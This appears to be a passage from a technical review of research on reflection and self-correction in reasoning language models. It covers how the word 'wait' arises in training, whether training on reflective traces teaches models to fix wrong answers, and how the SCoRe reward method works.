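Liu and colleagues also checked whether base models reflect before any reinforcement learning. They gave 500 competition problems to six base models, and nearly all of the models, including DeepSeek-V3-Base, wrote reflective phrases. In one reply about Pascal's triangle, that model wrote "\*awkward silence\* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." and then gave a correct formula for the number of entries.

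Their counts do not show how often base models write "wait", because they left the word off their list after it produced too many false positives. The list used phrases such as "recheck" and "think again" instead. "Check again" could also produce false positives, as when a model used it to describe trying the next number in a search, so they counted a reply only if GPT-4o-mini also classified it as reflective.

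To test whether reflection helps, researchers took questions on which R1-Zero sometimes reflected and sampled 100 replies to each. On nearly half of these questions, the replies with reflection were no more accurate than those without it. They were more accurate on the rest, so reflection may still be useful, but frequent reflection is not enough to explain R1-Zero's higher accuracy.

*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), by the company Essential AI, tests for reflection in 40 checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open family of models, saved during pretraining. Each checkpoint was given problems from six collections and had to continue faulty reasoning that ended in "Wait," for each one. In one condition the researchers planted the errors, and in the other the reasoning came from the model's own failed attempts. Reflection occurred at least once in 231 of 240 combinations of checkpoint and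 collection with planted errors, and in 154 of 240 with the model's own errors.

One instance is an easy threshold to meet, since the collections with planted errors contain between 605 and 9,070 problems. A more informative result is that checkpoints with more pretraining recovered from more errors, with an average correlation of 0.76 between accuracy and the logarithm of computing power. But the study counts every right answer as reflection, even if the model ignored the faulty reasoning and solved the problem from scratch. The researchers also supplied the "Wait,", so the experiment shows that a pretrained model can make use of the word but doesn't show that the model would write it unprompted.

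In *From Emergence to Control*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found that the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B reflected in 0.6% of its answers to competition problems. They then gave it the openings of traces by a fine-tuned version of the same model, each cut off just before that version wrote "wait". The base model reflected in 18.6% of these cases, compared with nearly 100% for the fine-tuned model. They conclude that the base model has a hidden capacity for reflection. Some of the increase may be imitation, because the openings were written in a reasoning model's chatty style.

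Self-correction can also develop without the word "wait". *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) describes an attempt to replicate R1-Zero in which the model learned complex self-correction but didn't write anything like "Wait, wait". So evidence that base models can reflect doesn't explain where the word comes from.

### Tracing the word through training

In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) counted how often 120 models wrote "wait", mainly on MATH-500, a set of competition math problems. They compared models before and after each kind of training, and treated the word as absent if it occurred less than once per 20,000 tokens.

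Researchers found 18 usable zero-RL runs that started from base models that didn't write "wait". Some runs were their own, and others came from earlier projects such as *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025). The word stayed absent in 17 of the 18, while accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 points across all the runs. In the researchers' own runs on Qwen2.5-Math, phrases like "hmm" and "hold on" did not replace it either.

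Some of that gain in accuracy is probably due to format, because the base model Qwen2.5-32B scored 10.8%, 35.8% or 50.4% depending on which project's prompt Kou and colleagues used. This doesn't affect the finding about "wait". The clearest comparison is between models that all started from Qwen2.5-32B.

| Model trained from Qwen2.5-32B | Training | Accuracy on MATH-500 | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
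|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Zero-RL | 91.4% | Under 0.01 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo 32B | Zero-RL | 83.8% | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Fine-tuning on traces | 89.5% | 3.25 |
| QwQ-32B | Initial fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 89.6% | 4.42 |

A model evidently doesn't need to write "wait" to solve these problems, since Open-Reasoner-Zero wrote it four times in 2.4 million tokens and was at least as accurate as the two models that used it constantly.

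Of 14 models fine-tuned on a teacher model's traces from bases that didn't write "wait", 13 learned to write it, at a median of 3.54 times per 1,000 tokens. The other, OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, opens its sentences with "but" and "perhaps" instead, which suggests that a student picks up whichever words its teacher's traces contain. Several of the 14 later had reinforcement learning too, but models that were only fine-tuned also learned the word. These counts don't show whether the models also learned to repair more errors.

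The conversational tone of these traces is partly deliberate. After R1-Zero, DeepSeek built DeepSeek-R1, whose traces many smaller models imitate. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that human annotators rewrote some reasoning in a natural, conversational style, and a language model then rewrote more examples to match. DeepSeek attributes the vivid style mainly to its own engineering and warns that the style may lead users to trust the model too much.

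OLMo-3, a later family from the makers of OLMo-2, allows a closer look because its developers released checkpoints from every stage.

| Stage of OLMo-3 7B | Accuracy on MATH-500 | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | 0.1% | 0.04 |
| After mid-training | 35.7% | 4.03 |
| Finished base model | 51.2% | 4.94 |
| After zero-RL | 84.9% | 12.68 |

The model began writing "wait" more often after mid-training, whose data included reasoning traces. The pretrained model solved almost none of the problems, so it may have had little occasion to reconsider anything. A human panel examined 27 uses of "wait" from each of these two stages and judged 2 from pretraining and 15 from mid-training to be reflective. Mid-training therefore seems to have changed how the model used the word as well as how often.

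By contrast, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 base model wrote "wait" only 0.16 times per 1,000 tokens, and the word disappeared after ordinary fine-tuning. Yet models in the OLMo-2 family recovered from errors when Essential AI supplied the word.

General-Reasoner-Qwen3-4B is the exception among the 18 zero-RL runs. Its base wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens, and the trained model wrote it 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens, mostly to open self-corrections such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here." Kou and colleagues suggest that the base already had a latent tendency to write the word, because Qwen3's pretraining included extra reasoning data. The base alone doesn't determine how often the trained model writes "wait", since the rate rose briefly to 0.08 and then fell to 0.03 when Kou and colleagues trained the same base with their own method.

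These comparisons are observational, and the models differ in their data and training methods as well as in whether they write "wait". The researchers could link the word's appearance to a training stage but not to particular training examples. All of the reinforcement learning used mathematics problems in English and models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

R1-Zero is about 20 times larger than the largest of these models, so the study can't show what happened in R1-Zero. Its base model wrote "wait" at least occasionally, and *DeepSeek-R1* states that the web pages used in pretraining contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. R1-Zero may have started with "wait" as a rare word and used it more and more during training. Testing this would require measuring how often DeepSeek-V3-Base writes "wait" per token.

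### Planting the word and training it away

A controlled experiment can avoid some of these problems. Kou and colleagues took Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which doesn't use "wait", and fine-tuned it on 512 correct traces whose sentences opened with "Wait,". They then trained it with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that makes every token in an answer more likely if the answer scores above the average for the same problem, and less likely if it scores below. They predicted that the word would spread.

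After fine-tuning, the model wrote "wait" 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, it didn't write the word once in 3.07 million tokens, and its accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%.

"Wait" might have disappeared simply because it came with long-winded text. Nearly half of the fine-tuned model's replies hit the 3,072-token limit and so received no reward. Training therefore favoured shorter replies, and the average length fell from 2,466 tokens to 767.

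The researchers repeated the experiment with a limit of 8,192 tokens and counted the word only in replies that finished. Its frequency still fell from 7.45 to less than 0.01 per 1,000 tokens, while accuracy rose from 43.9% to 68.2%. By the rule they had set in advance, this meant that training had penalised the word itself and not only long replies. The control is good but incomplete, because 23.3% of the fine-tuned model's replies still hit the higher limit and some pressure towards shorter replies remained.

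They also planted a neutral word, "Next,", in the same traces. With the shorter limit, reinforcement learning removed about 88% of these openers, so much of the loss applies to planted sentence openers in general. But it removed "wait" completely.

The planted "wait" probably contributed little to the reasoning, since the traces were correct and the researchers could replace the word with "Next," without changing anything else. The experiment therefore shows that reinforcement learning can remove a decorative "wait", but not what would happen to one that regularly leads to a correction.

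In OLMo-3, by contrast, zero-RL made "wait" more frequent, though here too the effect depended on the method. After 400 steps of the developers' training, the model used the word at 1.58 times the base model's rate. When Kou and colleagues trained the same base for 400 steps with their own version of GRPO, the rate was 0.81 times the base's. So a model can keep a word it learned in mid-training without using it more, and the same general approach can increase, preserve or eliminate the use of "wait". The study doesn't separate the effect of the method from that of how the model first learned the word.

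### Does "wait" still signal an error?

As "wait" became more common in OLMo-3, some of its uses became trivial. On one problem, the base model wrote the word 10 times, in sentences such as "Wait, is that correct?" The fully trained model's solution was about a quarter longer and used the word 36 times, including in "Wait, 2 is 2/1." Both solutions were right. If training had turned the word into a habit, it would appear equally often after right and wrong steps.

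Kou and colleagues had a model continue pairs of partial solutions. In each pair, one solution contained only correct steps and the other was a copy with one arithmetic error. They recorded whether "wait" appeared within the first two sentences of each continuation. The *hit rate* is the share of faulty solutions followed by "wait", and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of correct solutions followed by it.

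Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people notice faint signals, combines the two rates in a measure called *d′* ("d-prime"):

> *d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A *d′* of 0 means that the word is equally common after right and wrong steps, and higher values mean that it separates them better. A second measure, the *criterion*, shows how readily the model writes the word at all:

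> *c* = −½ × [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)]

A lower criterion means that the model writes "wait" more readily.

| OLMo-3 7B | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | *d′* | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 47.1% | 19.9% | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| After zero-RL | 73.7% | 25.4% | 1.29 | 0.01 |

The result contradicts the researchers' prediction that "wait" would lose its connection with errors. After zero-RL, "wait" followed more of the correct steps, but its use after errors increased much more. When the researchers counted any revision marker, *d′* also rose, from 0.57 to 1.09.

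How strongly a "wait" indicates an error also depends on how common errors are. If one step in ten were wrong and the rates from the test applied, then in 1,000 steps the trained model would write "wait" after about 74 of the 100 wrong steps and 229 of the 900 right ones. Only about a quarter of its uses would follow an error, compared with about a fifth for the base model. The word can therefore provide information about errors even when most reconsideration confirms an answer, as Kang and colleagues found it usually does in long traces.

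The test covers only planted arithmetic errors and records whether the model wrote the word, not whether it fixed the mistake. The change didn't appear in every model. In the 32-billion-parameter OLMo-3.1 Think, which was fine-tuned before reinforcement learning, *d′* for any revision marker went from 0.97 to 0.86, a change too small to distinguish from no effect.

### An automated judge that reversed the trend

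Researchers often have another language model read the traces for signs of revision instead of counting words. *SimpleRL-Zoo*, for example, used GPT-4o to label backtracking and verification during zero-RL. These labels are useful only if the judge makes similar errors on traces from early and late in training.

Kou and colleagues checked two judges against ten human annotators with PhD-level training in related fields. The annotators discussed 60 sentences from the OLMo-3 base and from a late stage of its zero-RL training, and agreed on whether each one revised something. The table gives the estimated share of all sentences that revise something, weighted to correct for how the researchers picked the sample.

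| Who labelled the sentences | Base model | Late in zero-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Human panel | 1.3% | 15.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.5% | 12.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.0% | 12.9% |

Revision became more common during training, according to both the human panel and gpt-oss-20b. Qwen2.5-7B's labels showed it becoming half as common, because this judge greatly overcounted revisions in the base model's text. A researcher who relied on Qwen2.5-7B would have concluded that reinforcement learning reduced revision.

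The usual check, agreement with the panel, would hardly have revealed that a judge's errors were concentrated in one stage. Agreement measured by kappa was 0.64 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.71 for gpt-oss-20b, but kappa was calculated over the sentences from both stages together.

The human figures are rough as well. The sample has so few sentences that the 95% interval for the 15.9% runs from 4.4% to 36.0%. The annotators reached their labels by discussion, so nobody knows how often they would have agreed independently. Qwen2.5-7B is also a small model, and the audit doesn't show that GPT-4o makes the same mistake.

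Qwen2.5-7B made the opposite error when judging a different task. The researchers inserted "Wait," after correct steps to test whether the word itself makes a model revise. In 40 of the resulting passages, Qwen2.5-7B caught only 26.8% of the revisions the panel had found. A program that looked for changed numbers did no better, as a larger language model confirmed only 5 of 50 changes the program had flagged. The researchers therefore consider the test inconclusive.

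## Does training on reflective reasoning teach models to fix wrong answers?

Training on reflective traces makes models more accurate, but the most direct tests suggest that the gain comes mainly from better first answers. Fine-tuning on these traces reliably teaches a model to write "wait". To test whether it also teaches the model to fix wrong answers, Kang and colleagues varied how much reflection the training traces contained in one experiment, and how often that reflection corrected an error in another.

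### Adding more reflection to the traces

The researchers collected solutions to mathematics problems from two teacher models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B. They kept the traces that ended with the right answer and stated it as a candidate more than six times. They cut each trace after its first candidate answer, its second, and so on up to the sixth. At each cut they inserted the marker that ends the reasoning and had the teacher write its final reply, so that no trace stopped abruptly.

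This produced six training sets, each trimmed to 28 million tokens. Traces with more candidates are longer, so the set with one candidate per trace covered 6,754 problems, while the set with six covered only 3,405.

The students were Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, which averaged 7.9% and 35.3% on five mathematics tests before training. The table shows how much higher the two students' average score was after training on six candidates per trace than after training on one.

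| Teacher | Total gain | From better first answers | From later reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.05 points | 3.75 points | 0.3 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.8 points | 2.65 points | 1.15 points |

With Qwen3-8B as the teacher, the students wrote 5,636 more tokens of reflection per trace, but that reflection added only 0.3 points, or 7% of the gain. With DeepSeek-R1's traces, reflection accounted for 30% of the gain, and first answers still contributed most of it.

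The student models had little chance to learn to fix wrong answers from these traces. Kang and colleagues state that every trace in the six sets solves its problem. Each set cuts the traces at a different candidate answer, from the first to the sixth, and a cut trace solves its problem only if its last candidate is right. The first six candidates must therefore all have been right, and the added reflection only confirmed them.

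The researchers suggest that confirmation improves first answers because a trace with more reflection shows the student several ways to solve the same problem. The students used about as many tokens as before to reach their first answer, so longer thinking doesn't explain the improvement. Comparing them with students trained on several separate solutions to each problem would show whether the reflective form matters.

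### Adding more repairs

The second experiment tests repair more directly. Kang and colleagues found about 6,000 problems for which Qwen3-8B had written both a corrective trace, which changed a wrong candidate answer to a right one at least once, and a trace in which every candidate was right. They built five training sets from these problems, varying the share of problems that came with a corrective trace.

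To score the students, they calculated the chance that a wrong candidate answer was followed by a right one.

| Problems with a corrective trace | Llama: wrong candidate followed by right | Llama: accuracy | Qwen: wrong candidate followed by right | Qwen: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 26.9% | 4.1% | 44.1% |
| 25% | 5.9% | 26.2% | 4.6% | 44.8% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 27.3% | 4.5% | 43.1% |
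| 75% | 5.0% | 25.6% | 4.3% | 44.4% |
| 100% | 5.3% | 26.6% | 3.6% | 44.1% |

Neither student model got better at fixing wrong answers as the share of training traces with corrections rose, and Qwen did worst when every trace contained one. A lack of errors to fix can't explain this, because Llama still got almost three quarters of its final answers wrong. Many of those problems may have been too hard for Llama, in which case checking its work would not have helped.

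Like the share of corrective reflections, these percentages fall whenever a model repeats itself, so they are not repair rates for whole traces. A student that states a wrong answer four times and then corrects it scores only one in four.

The "0%" and "100%" training sets also differed less than their labels suggest. A corrective trace needed only one correction and could also contain many confirmations. The other traces could contain corrections to intermediate steps, as long as the first candidate answer was right. So the experiment shows that more examples of corrected answers didn't help, but it doesn't show that student models learn nothing about correcting errors from traces in general. Showing that would require taking the same measurement before training.

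Tsui did include such a comparison in the experiment with planted errors, and fine-tuning on traces greatly improved recovery. The two results are compatible if training on traces teaches a model to correct errors it was already able to fix, and if most of its own wrong answers come from problems it can't solve.

### Is reinforcement learning different?

Kang and colleagues also compared two models before and after reinforcement learning. First answers again accounted for nearly all of the improvement.

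| Model after reinforcement learning | Gain from first answers | Gain from later reflection |
|---|---|---|
| MiroMind-M1-RL-7B | +7.7 points | +0.1 points |
| MiroMind-M1-RL-32B | +4.6 points | +0.3 points |

Training could have modestly improved repair despite these figures, because better first answers leave fewer errors to correct. Suppose a model gets 60% of its first answers right and reflection adds 3 points, a net repair of 7.5% of its errors. If training raises first-answer accuracy by 7.7 points and the gain from reflection by 0.1, reflection now adds 3.1 points when 32.3% of first answers are wrong, a net repair of 9.6%. The remaining errors are probably also harder to correct.

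*The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*, a later study by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), reached a different conclusion about reinforcement learning. The researchers trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B to multiply four-digit by five-digit numbers. They fine-tuned one on solutions with explicit rechecking and another on solutions without it, and trained the third with reinforcement learning. They then tested each version on problem sizes it hadn't seen in training, with 100 problems per size.

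| Digits in the two numbers | Untrained | Fine-tuned, no reflection | Fine-tuned, with reflection | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 74% | 75% | 96% | 98% |
| 3 × 5 | 5% | 6% | 94% | 92% |
| 3 × 6 | 1% | 2% | 49% | 90% |
| 3 × 7 | 4% | 1% | 4% | 72% |
| 3 × 9 | 1% | 1% | 0% | 34% |

Fine-tuning on reflective traces helped a lot on the easier problems, but only the model trained with reinforcement learning could handle the harder ones. Even on the hardest problems, that model rejected an estimated 40% to 60% of its wrong attempts and tried again. The model fine-tuned on reflective traces rejected almost none of its wrong attempts on those problems and mostly repeated its first answer.

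To work out how much this matters, let *s* be the chance that an attempt is right, *c* the chance that the model accepts a right attempt, and *w* the chance that it rejects a wrong one. If every new attempt has the same chance of success, the formula that Zhao and colleagues use can be written as:

> accuracy = *s* × *c* ÷ [*s* × *c* + (1 − *s*) × (1 − *w*)]

A model that gets 20% of its attempts right and accepts everything scores 20%. If it rejects half its wrong attempts and accepts all its right ones, it scores 33%. Rejecting wrong answers can therefore help a lot even when the model is no better at multiplication.

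Zhao and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning generalised better mainly because of better decisions of this kind, but their figures don't support this for the harder problems. On 3 × 7 multiplication, the fine-tuned model scored 4% and accepted nearly all of its right attempts, so by the formula only about 4% of its attempts can have been right. Had it also rejected 60% of its wrong attempts, it would have scored about 9%, still far below 72%. Most of the gap must come from better multiplication, which agrees with what Kang and colleagues found. The difference in how often the two models reject wrong answers is still important, because it shows that the fine-tuned model had learned to write out checks without learning to recognise wrong answers.

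The paper attributes this difference to how training distributes credit. A worked solution can run to hundreds of tokens, while a decision to reject it takes only a few, so a model that learns by imitating text gets most of its training signal from the solution. Reinforcement learning gives the decision and the solution the same credit for a right final answer. However, the paper's proof covers a penalty that keeps a model close to an earlier version of itself, and the paper treats fine-tuning as similar to that penalty. The proof therefore supports a plausible explanation of why imitation might fail to teach models to fix wrong answers, but it doesn't establish that imitation must fail.

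### Predicting a correction and making one

A model can learn to predict corrections without learning to make them. Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, tested this with two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They took the models' own wrong solutions and had GPT-5.6 Sol mark an error in each and write an instruction for fixing it. A copy of the model being trained, which could also see a worked solution, then continued from the error. They kept the continuations that reached the right answer and made sense without the worked solution.

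In the baseline training, the student writes a solution, and a copy of the student that is given the worked solution supplies a target for each token. The researchers replaced 25%, 50% or all of this training with imitation of the corrections. The larger the share of corrections, the better the students predicted corrections for new problems. But when the students had to continue from an error themselves, all three groups were less accurate than the baseline. Training only on corrections also lowered accuracy on five competition tests, by 7.25 points for the smaller model and 2.42 for the larger.

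This pilot used only 25 and 20 test questions, and the untrained models already got 86% to 92% of them right, so there was little room to improve. The result still shows why a good score on predicting corrections is not enough. A student predicting the next token of a correction sees all the preceding text, including the diagnosis of the error, but it has to produce that diagnosis itself when it writes its own correction.

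*Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) describes a similar gap in a system that solves puzzles such as Sudoku. The model learns from failed lines of reasoning to issue a command to backtrack. The system then returns it to an earlier step and inserts a short note on what went wrong. Learning to issue the command doesn't by itself teach the model how to continue after the note, so the training also includes examples of what to do next.

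Models trained on many reflective traces still struggle with errors in their own reasoning. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested five models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, all fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's traces. When they inserted a complete but wrong line of reasoning into each model's trace and let the model continue, accuracy dropped sharply. Adding "But wait, let me think again" helped considerably, but the models remained far less accurate than when they solved the problems from scratch.

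Part of the difficulty in this case was that the models were also poor at judging whether such reasoning was correct. But when asked, they were good at recognising reasoning about an entirely different question, and they still tended to carry on with it when it appeared in their own trace. These results show what the traces failed to teach, but Yang and colleagues didn't test the models before fine-tuning, so we can't tell whether the traces taught them anything.

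### Training that does seem to teach repair

Some methods work better when the training examples come from the model's own mistakes. *Self-Distillation Zero* trains a model on about 6,000 of its own solutions, each followed by a successful revision. This raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's average accuracy on eight mathematics and coding tests from 49.8% to 57.6%. Training on 15,000 solutions from DeepSeek-R1 raised it only to 50.0%, and training on the model's own correct answers, without the failed attempts, raised it to 54.3%. The trained model also gained more from revision than the original did, but this test used oracle feedback, so the model didn't have to detect its own errors, unlike the models trained by Kang and colleagues.

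Training can also make models more selective about when they use reflective words. *OPD-Aha* (2026) follows a student model as it learns to reason about images. Early in training, reflective words became more likely everywhere. Later, the increase faded at most points but persisted just before the student began to reflect. This suggests that the student learned when to use the words, but not that its reflections corrected more answers.

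In *REIN* (2026), a model trained both to reflect and to decline questions corrected 82 of its 747 wrong drafts (11.0%) and made 22 of its 2,454 right ones wrong (0.9%). Those are good rates for a model that starts with 77% of its drafts right, since correcting about 3% of its wrong drafts would have offset the new errors. Showing that the training produced this result would require measuring both rates before training as well.

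In *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on critiques the models had written of their own solutions, keeping only critiques that reached the right answer. For a 7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on four tests rose from 58.5% to 61.7%, compared with 59.1% after training on the same number of its own right solutions. They also report a higher "effective reflection ratio", the share of all reflective keywords that occur in responses with a right answer. This ratio is a less suitable measure of self-correction because it can rise when first answers improve, even if no reflection corrects anything. For example, if every response contained ten such keywords, the ratio would equal accuracy.

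Fine-tuning doesn't always increase reflection. In *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026), training a model to imitate worked solutions lengthened its average trace from 7,148 to 8,361 tokens but made it backtrack less often. The paper attributes the extra length to imitating wordy examples. Reinforcement learning left the length and the overall amount of backtracking almost unchanged but shifted the backtracking towards problems the model could solve.

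### How reflective text can help later training

Training on reflective text can also prepare a model for reinforcement learning. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* using Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. After the same reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-3B solved about 60% of the problems and Llama-3.2-3B about 30%.

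Before this training, Qwen already checked its results and abandoned failing approaches fairly often, while Llama rarely did either. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that occurs in some successful attempts, so it had little of this behaviour to strengthen in Llama.

The researchers therefore fine-tuned Llama on a small number of Countdown solutions written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These solutions contained backtracking, either alone or with other habits such as checking. After reinforcement learning, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. Two controls ruled out extra length as the cause. Llama stayed at about 30% to 35% when the examples contained either no reasoning or meaningless filler as long as the reflective solutions.

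Training on examples that all ended in wrong answers worked as well as training on correct ones. A failed search in Countdown can still contain many sound checks, such as noticing that 8 × 35 is 280 and therefore too high. A model trained on such searches can learn to try something, check the result and move on. Reinforcement learning then rewards the searches that succeed.

Gandhi and colleagues got a similar result with more general text. They selected mathematical web pages that contained these habits, had a language model rewrite them as questions with reasoning and answers, and continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of the rewritten text. Llama again caught up with Qwen after reinforcement learning. It improved much less when the pretraining text came from pages with few signs of these habits.

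These experiments measure accuracy after reinforcement learning, so they are only indirect evidence of repair. Some of the gain probably comes from functional revision, because a successful Countdown search often rejects several attempts before it reaches the target. But checking an attempt in Countdown takes only simple arithmetic, and both main models were small. Kang and colleagues' experiments used student models on competition mathematics, where checking an answer can be almost as hard as finding it.

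Putting the checks into words turned out to be unnecessary. Early in training, Qwen wrote explicit checks, such as remarking that a result was too high. Later it often tried one combination after another until it found the right one, without commenting on the failures.

Reflective examples also help in medicine, where there is no such simple check. In the 2,000 training examples used in *MedReflect* (2025), the model asks itself a question about its reasoning and then answers it. Training with only the questions or only the answers beat training on the same examples without reflection, and including both worked best. Outside medicine and mathematics, the benefit can be small. In *Recursive Offline Distillation via Entropy Gain Sampling and Answer Mixing*, Goncharov, Vyazhev and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on DeepSeek V4's answers to exam questions in 14 subjects. When DeepSeek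 V4 first corrected its wrong reasoning traces using the answer key, the small models' average accuracy rose from 51.6% to 52.5%. The difference disappeared when the small models' reasoning was more tightly limited.

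## Which training rewards produce real revision?

The rewards that have improved revision are based on the answer a model gives after reconsidering, but they have mostly taught models to stop changing right answers to wrong ones. Fewer rewards have led models to correct more of their wrong answers. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) introduced the best-known method, SCoRe, in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on competition mathematics and Gemini 1.0 Pro on short programming tasks.

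Each model answered a problem, was asked to correct the error "if any", and answered again. A program checked both answers during training. In the tests, the model wasn't told whether its first answer was right, so the results measure intrinsic self-correction.

### Why imitating corrections failed

Before turning to reinforcement learning, Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on corrections built from its own output. One method, STaR, kept cases where the model had corrected a wrong answer. The other, Pair-SFT, matched each wrong solution with a separate correct solution to the same problem. They also tried adding examples where both answers were correct. The table gives results on 500 mathematics problems, with repair and damage rates calculated from the paper's figures.

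| Training examples | First answer right | Second answer right | Repair rate | Damage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 52.6% | 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% | 35.4% |
| STaR, with right-to-right examples | 53.6% | 54.0% | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11.3% | 6.9% |
| Pair-SFT, with right-to-right examples | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |

Every STaR example began with a wrong answer, so the model saw no cases in which it should keep its answer, and it changed even more right answers to wrong ones. Adding such cases reduced these errors, but the model also corrected fewer wrong answers. In the last row, the model's first answers were slightly better, but it no longer corrected or spoiled any of them. This is *behaviour collapse*, in which a model learns to give better first answers and stops changing them.

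Imitation is also weakened by differences between the errors in the training examples and the errors the model makes later. As Pair-SFT training went on, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of answers from the original model but worse at correcting its own new ones. The same problem appeared in programming. Pair-SFT raised the share of another model's faulty programs that Gemini could repair from 47.3% to 59.8%, close to SCoRe's 60.6%. But when the Pair-SFT model revised its own programs, its accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%.

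### Why rewarding only the second answer also failed

Reinforcement learning removes this mismatch because the model practises on errors it is currently making. Kumar and colleagues first tried the obvious reward of 1 for a correct second answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first and second answers both became more accurate, but the gap between them did not grow, and before long the model rarely changed its answer.

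In the cinema problem, a model that answers 60 and then 42 earns a reward of 1, and so does a model that answers 42 twice. The same network writes both answers, so anything it learns about solving the problem can improve the first answer too. If the model can learn to solve the training problems on the first try, it can earn the same reward without learning to revise. This is a weakness on new problems, where some first answers will still be wrong.

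### Two stages and a progress bonus

SCoRe uses two training stages to try to prevent collapse. In the first stage, only the model's second answer earns a reward, and a penalty keeps its first answers close to those of the original model. The penalty is based on KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Since the model can't easily improve its first answers, it has to increase its reward by improving the second.

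The second stage rewards both answers and adds a progress bonus to the reward for the second. If *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the rewards for the first and second answers, each 0 or 1, then:

> progress bonus = α × (*r*₂ − *r*₁)

Kumar and colleagues set α to 10, which gives these values:

| Transition | Progress bonus | Total reward for the second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong to right | +10 | 11 |
| Right to right | 0 | 1 |
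| Wrong to wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Right to wrong | −10 | −10 |

Once the model has written its first answer, the bonus gives it as much incentive to keep a right answer as to correct a wrong one. If the first answer was wrong, a right second answer earns 11 instead of 0. If the first was right, a right second answer earns 1 instead of −10. The difference is 11 points either way, compared with 1 point without the bonus. On average, the bonus therefore makes the second answer count for 11 times as much, relative to the first answer and to the penalties for drifting from the original model.

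Removing parts of the method shows how much each contributed on the mathematics problems:

| Version | First answer right | Second answer right | Net change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | +4.4 |
| Without the progress bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% | +2.6 |
| Without the first stage | 59.2% | 61.4% | +2.2 |
| With STaR in the second stage | 56.2% | 58.4% | +2.2 |
| Reward for a single answer only | 61.8% | 59.4% | −2.4 |

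The progress bonus accounts for a difference of only nine problems out of 500, so its separate effect is uncertain. There is stronger evidence that some training on second answers is necessary, because ordinary reinforcement learning on a single answer left the model worse off when it revised.

A developer could also use that ordinary training without revision, which would give 61.8%. SCoRe's second answer beats this by 2.6 points but requires the model to write two solutions. Kumar and colleagues made a fairer comparison by allowing each method 32 solutions per problem. Majority voting over 32 fresh solutions raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while voting over 16 solutions, each revised once, raised it by 10.5, so revision improved accuracy more than additional fresh attempts did.

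### What SCoRe improved

On mathematics, SCoRe mainly taught the model to leave right answers alone. The results on HumanEval, a programming test, were quite different. This table shows the shares of all problems on which the model corrected a wrong answer or changed a right answer to a wrong one.

| Test and model | Repaired | Damaged | Net change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, original model | 4.6% | 15.8% | −11.2 |
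| Mathematics, SCoRe | 5.8% | 1.4% | +4.4 |
| HumanEval, original model | 7.9% | 4.9% | +3.0 |
| HumanEval, SCoRe | 15.2% | 3.0% | +12.2 |

The net change on mathematics improved by 15.6 points. Of these, 14.4 came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones (7 instead of 79) and 1.2 from correcting more wrong answers (29 instead of 23). These counts understate the improvement in correction, because SCoRe's better first answers left 200 errors to correct instead of 237. The share of errors corrected rose from 9.7% to 14.5%, although with so few corrections the increase could be due to chance.

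The 15.6-point gain also depends partly on how badly the original model responded when asked for a correction. With the prompts from Self-Refine, the same model lost only 1.0 point without SCoRe's training. SCoRe does 5.4 points better than that, 2.6 from correcting more wrong answers and 2.8 from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. Better prompting could therefore have prevented many of the harmful changes that SCoRe's training removed.

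HumanEval provides better evidence that training can teach a model to repair its answers. First-answer accuracy hardly changed, from 88 of 164 programs right before training to 86 after. The trained model repaired 25 of its 78 faulty programs, while the original model repaired 13 of 76. The additional repairs account for 7.3 points of the 9.2-point improvement in net change. The two tests used different models, so the tasks alone may not explain the contrast.

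The model can make these repairs without revision markers. In one example, it has to find the remainder when 4 × 6 × 8 is divided by 7. It first answers 1, then rewrites the solution and correctly answers 3, without mentioning a mistake. It had been asked for only the final solution.

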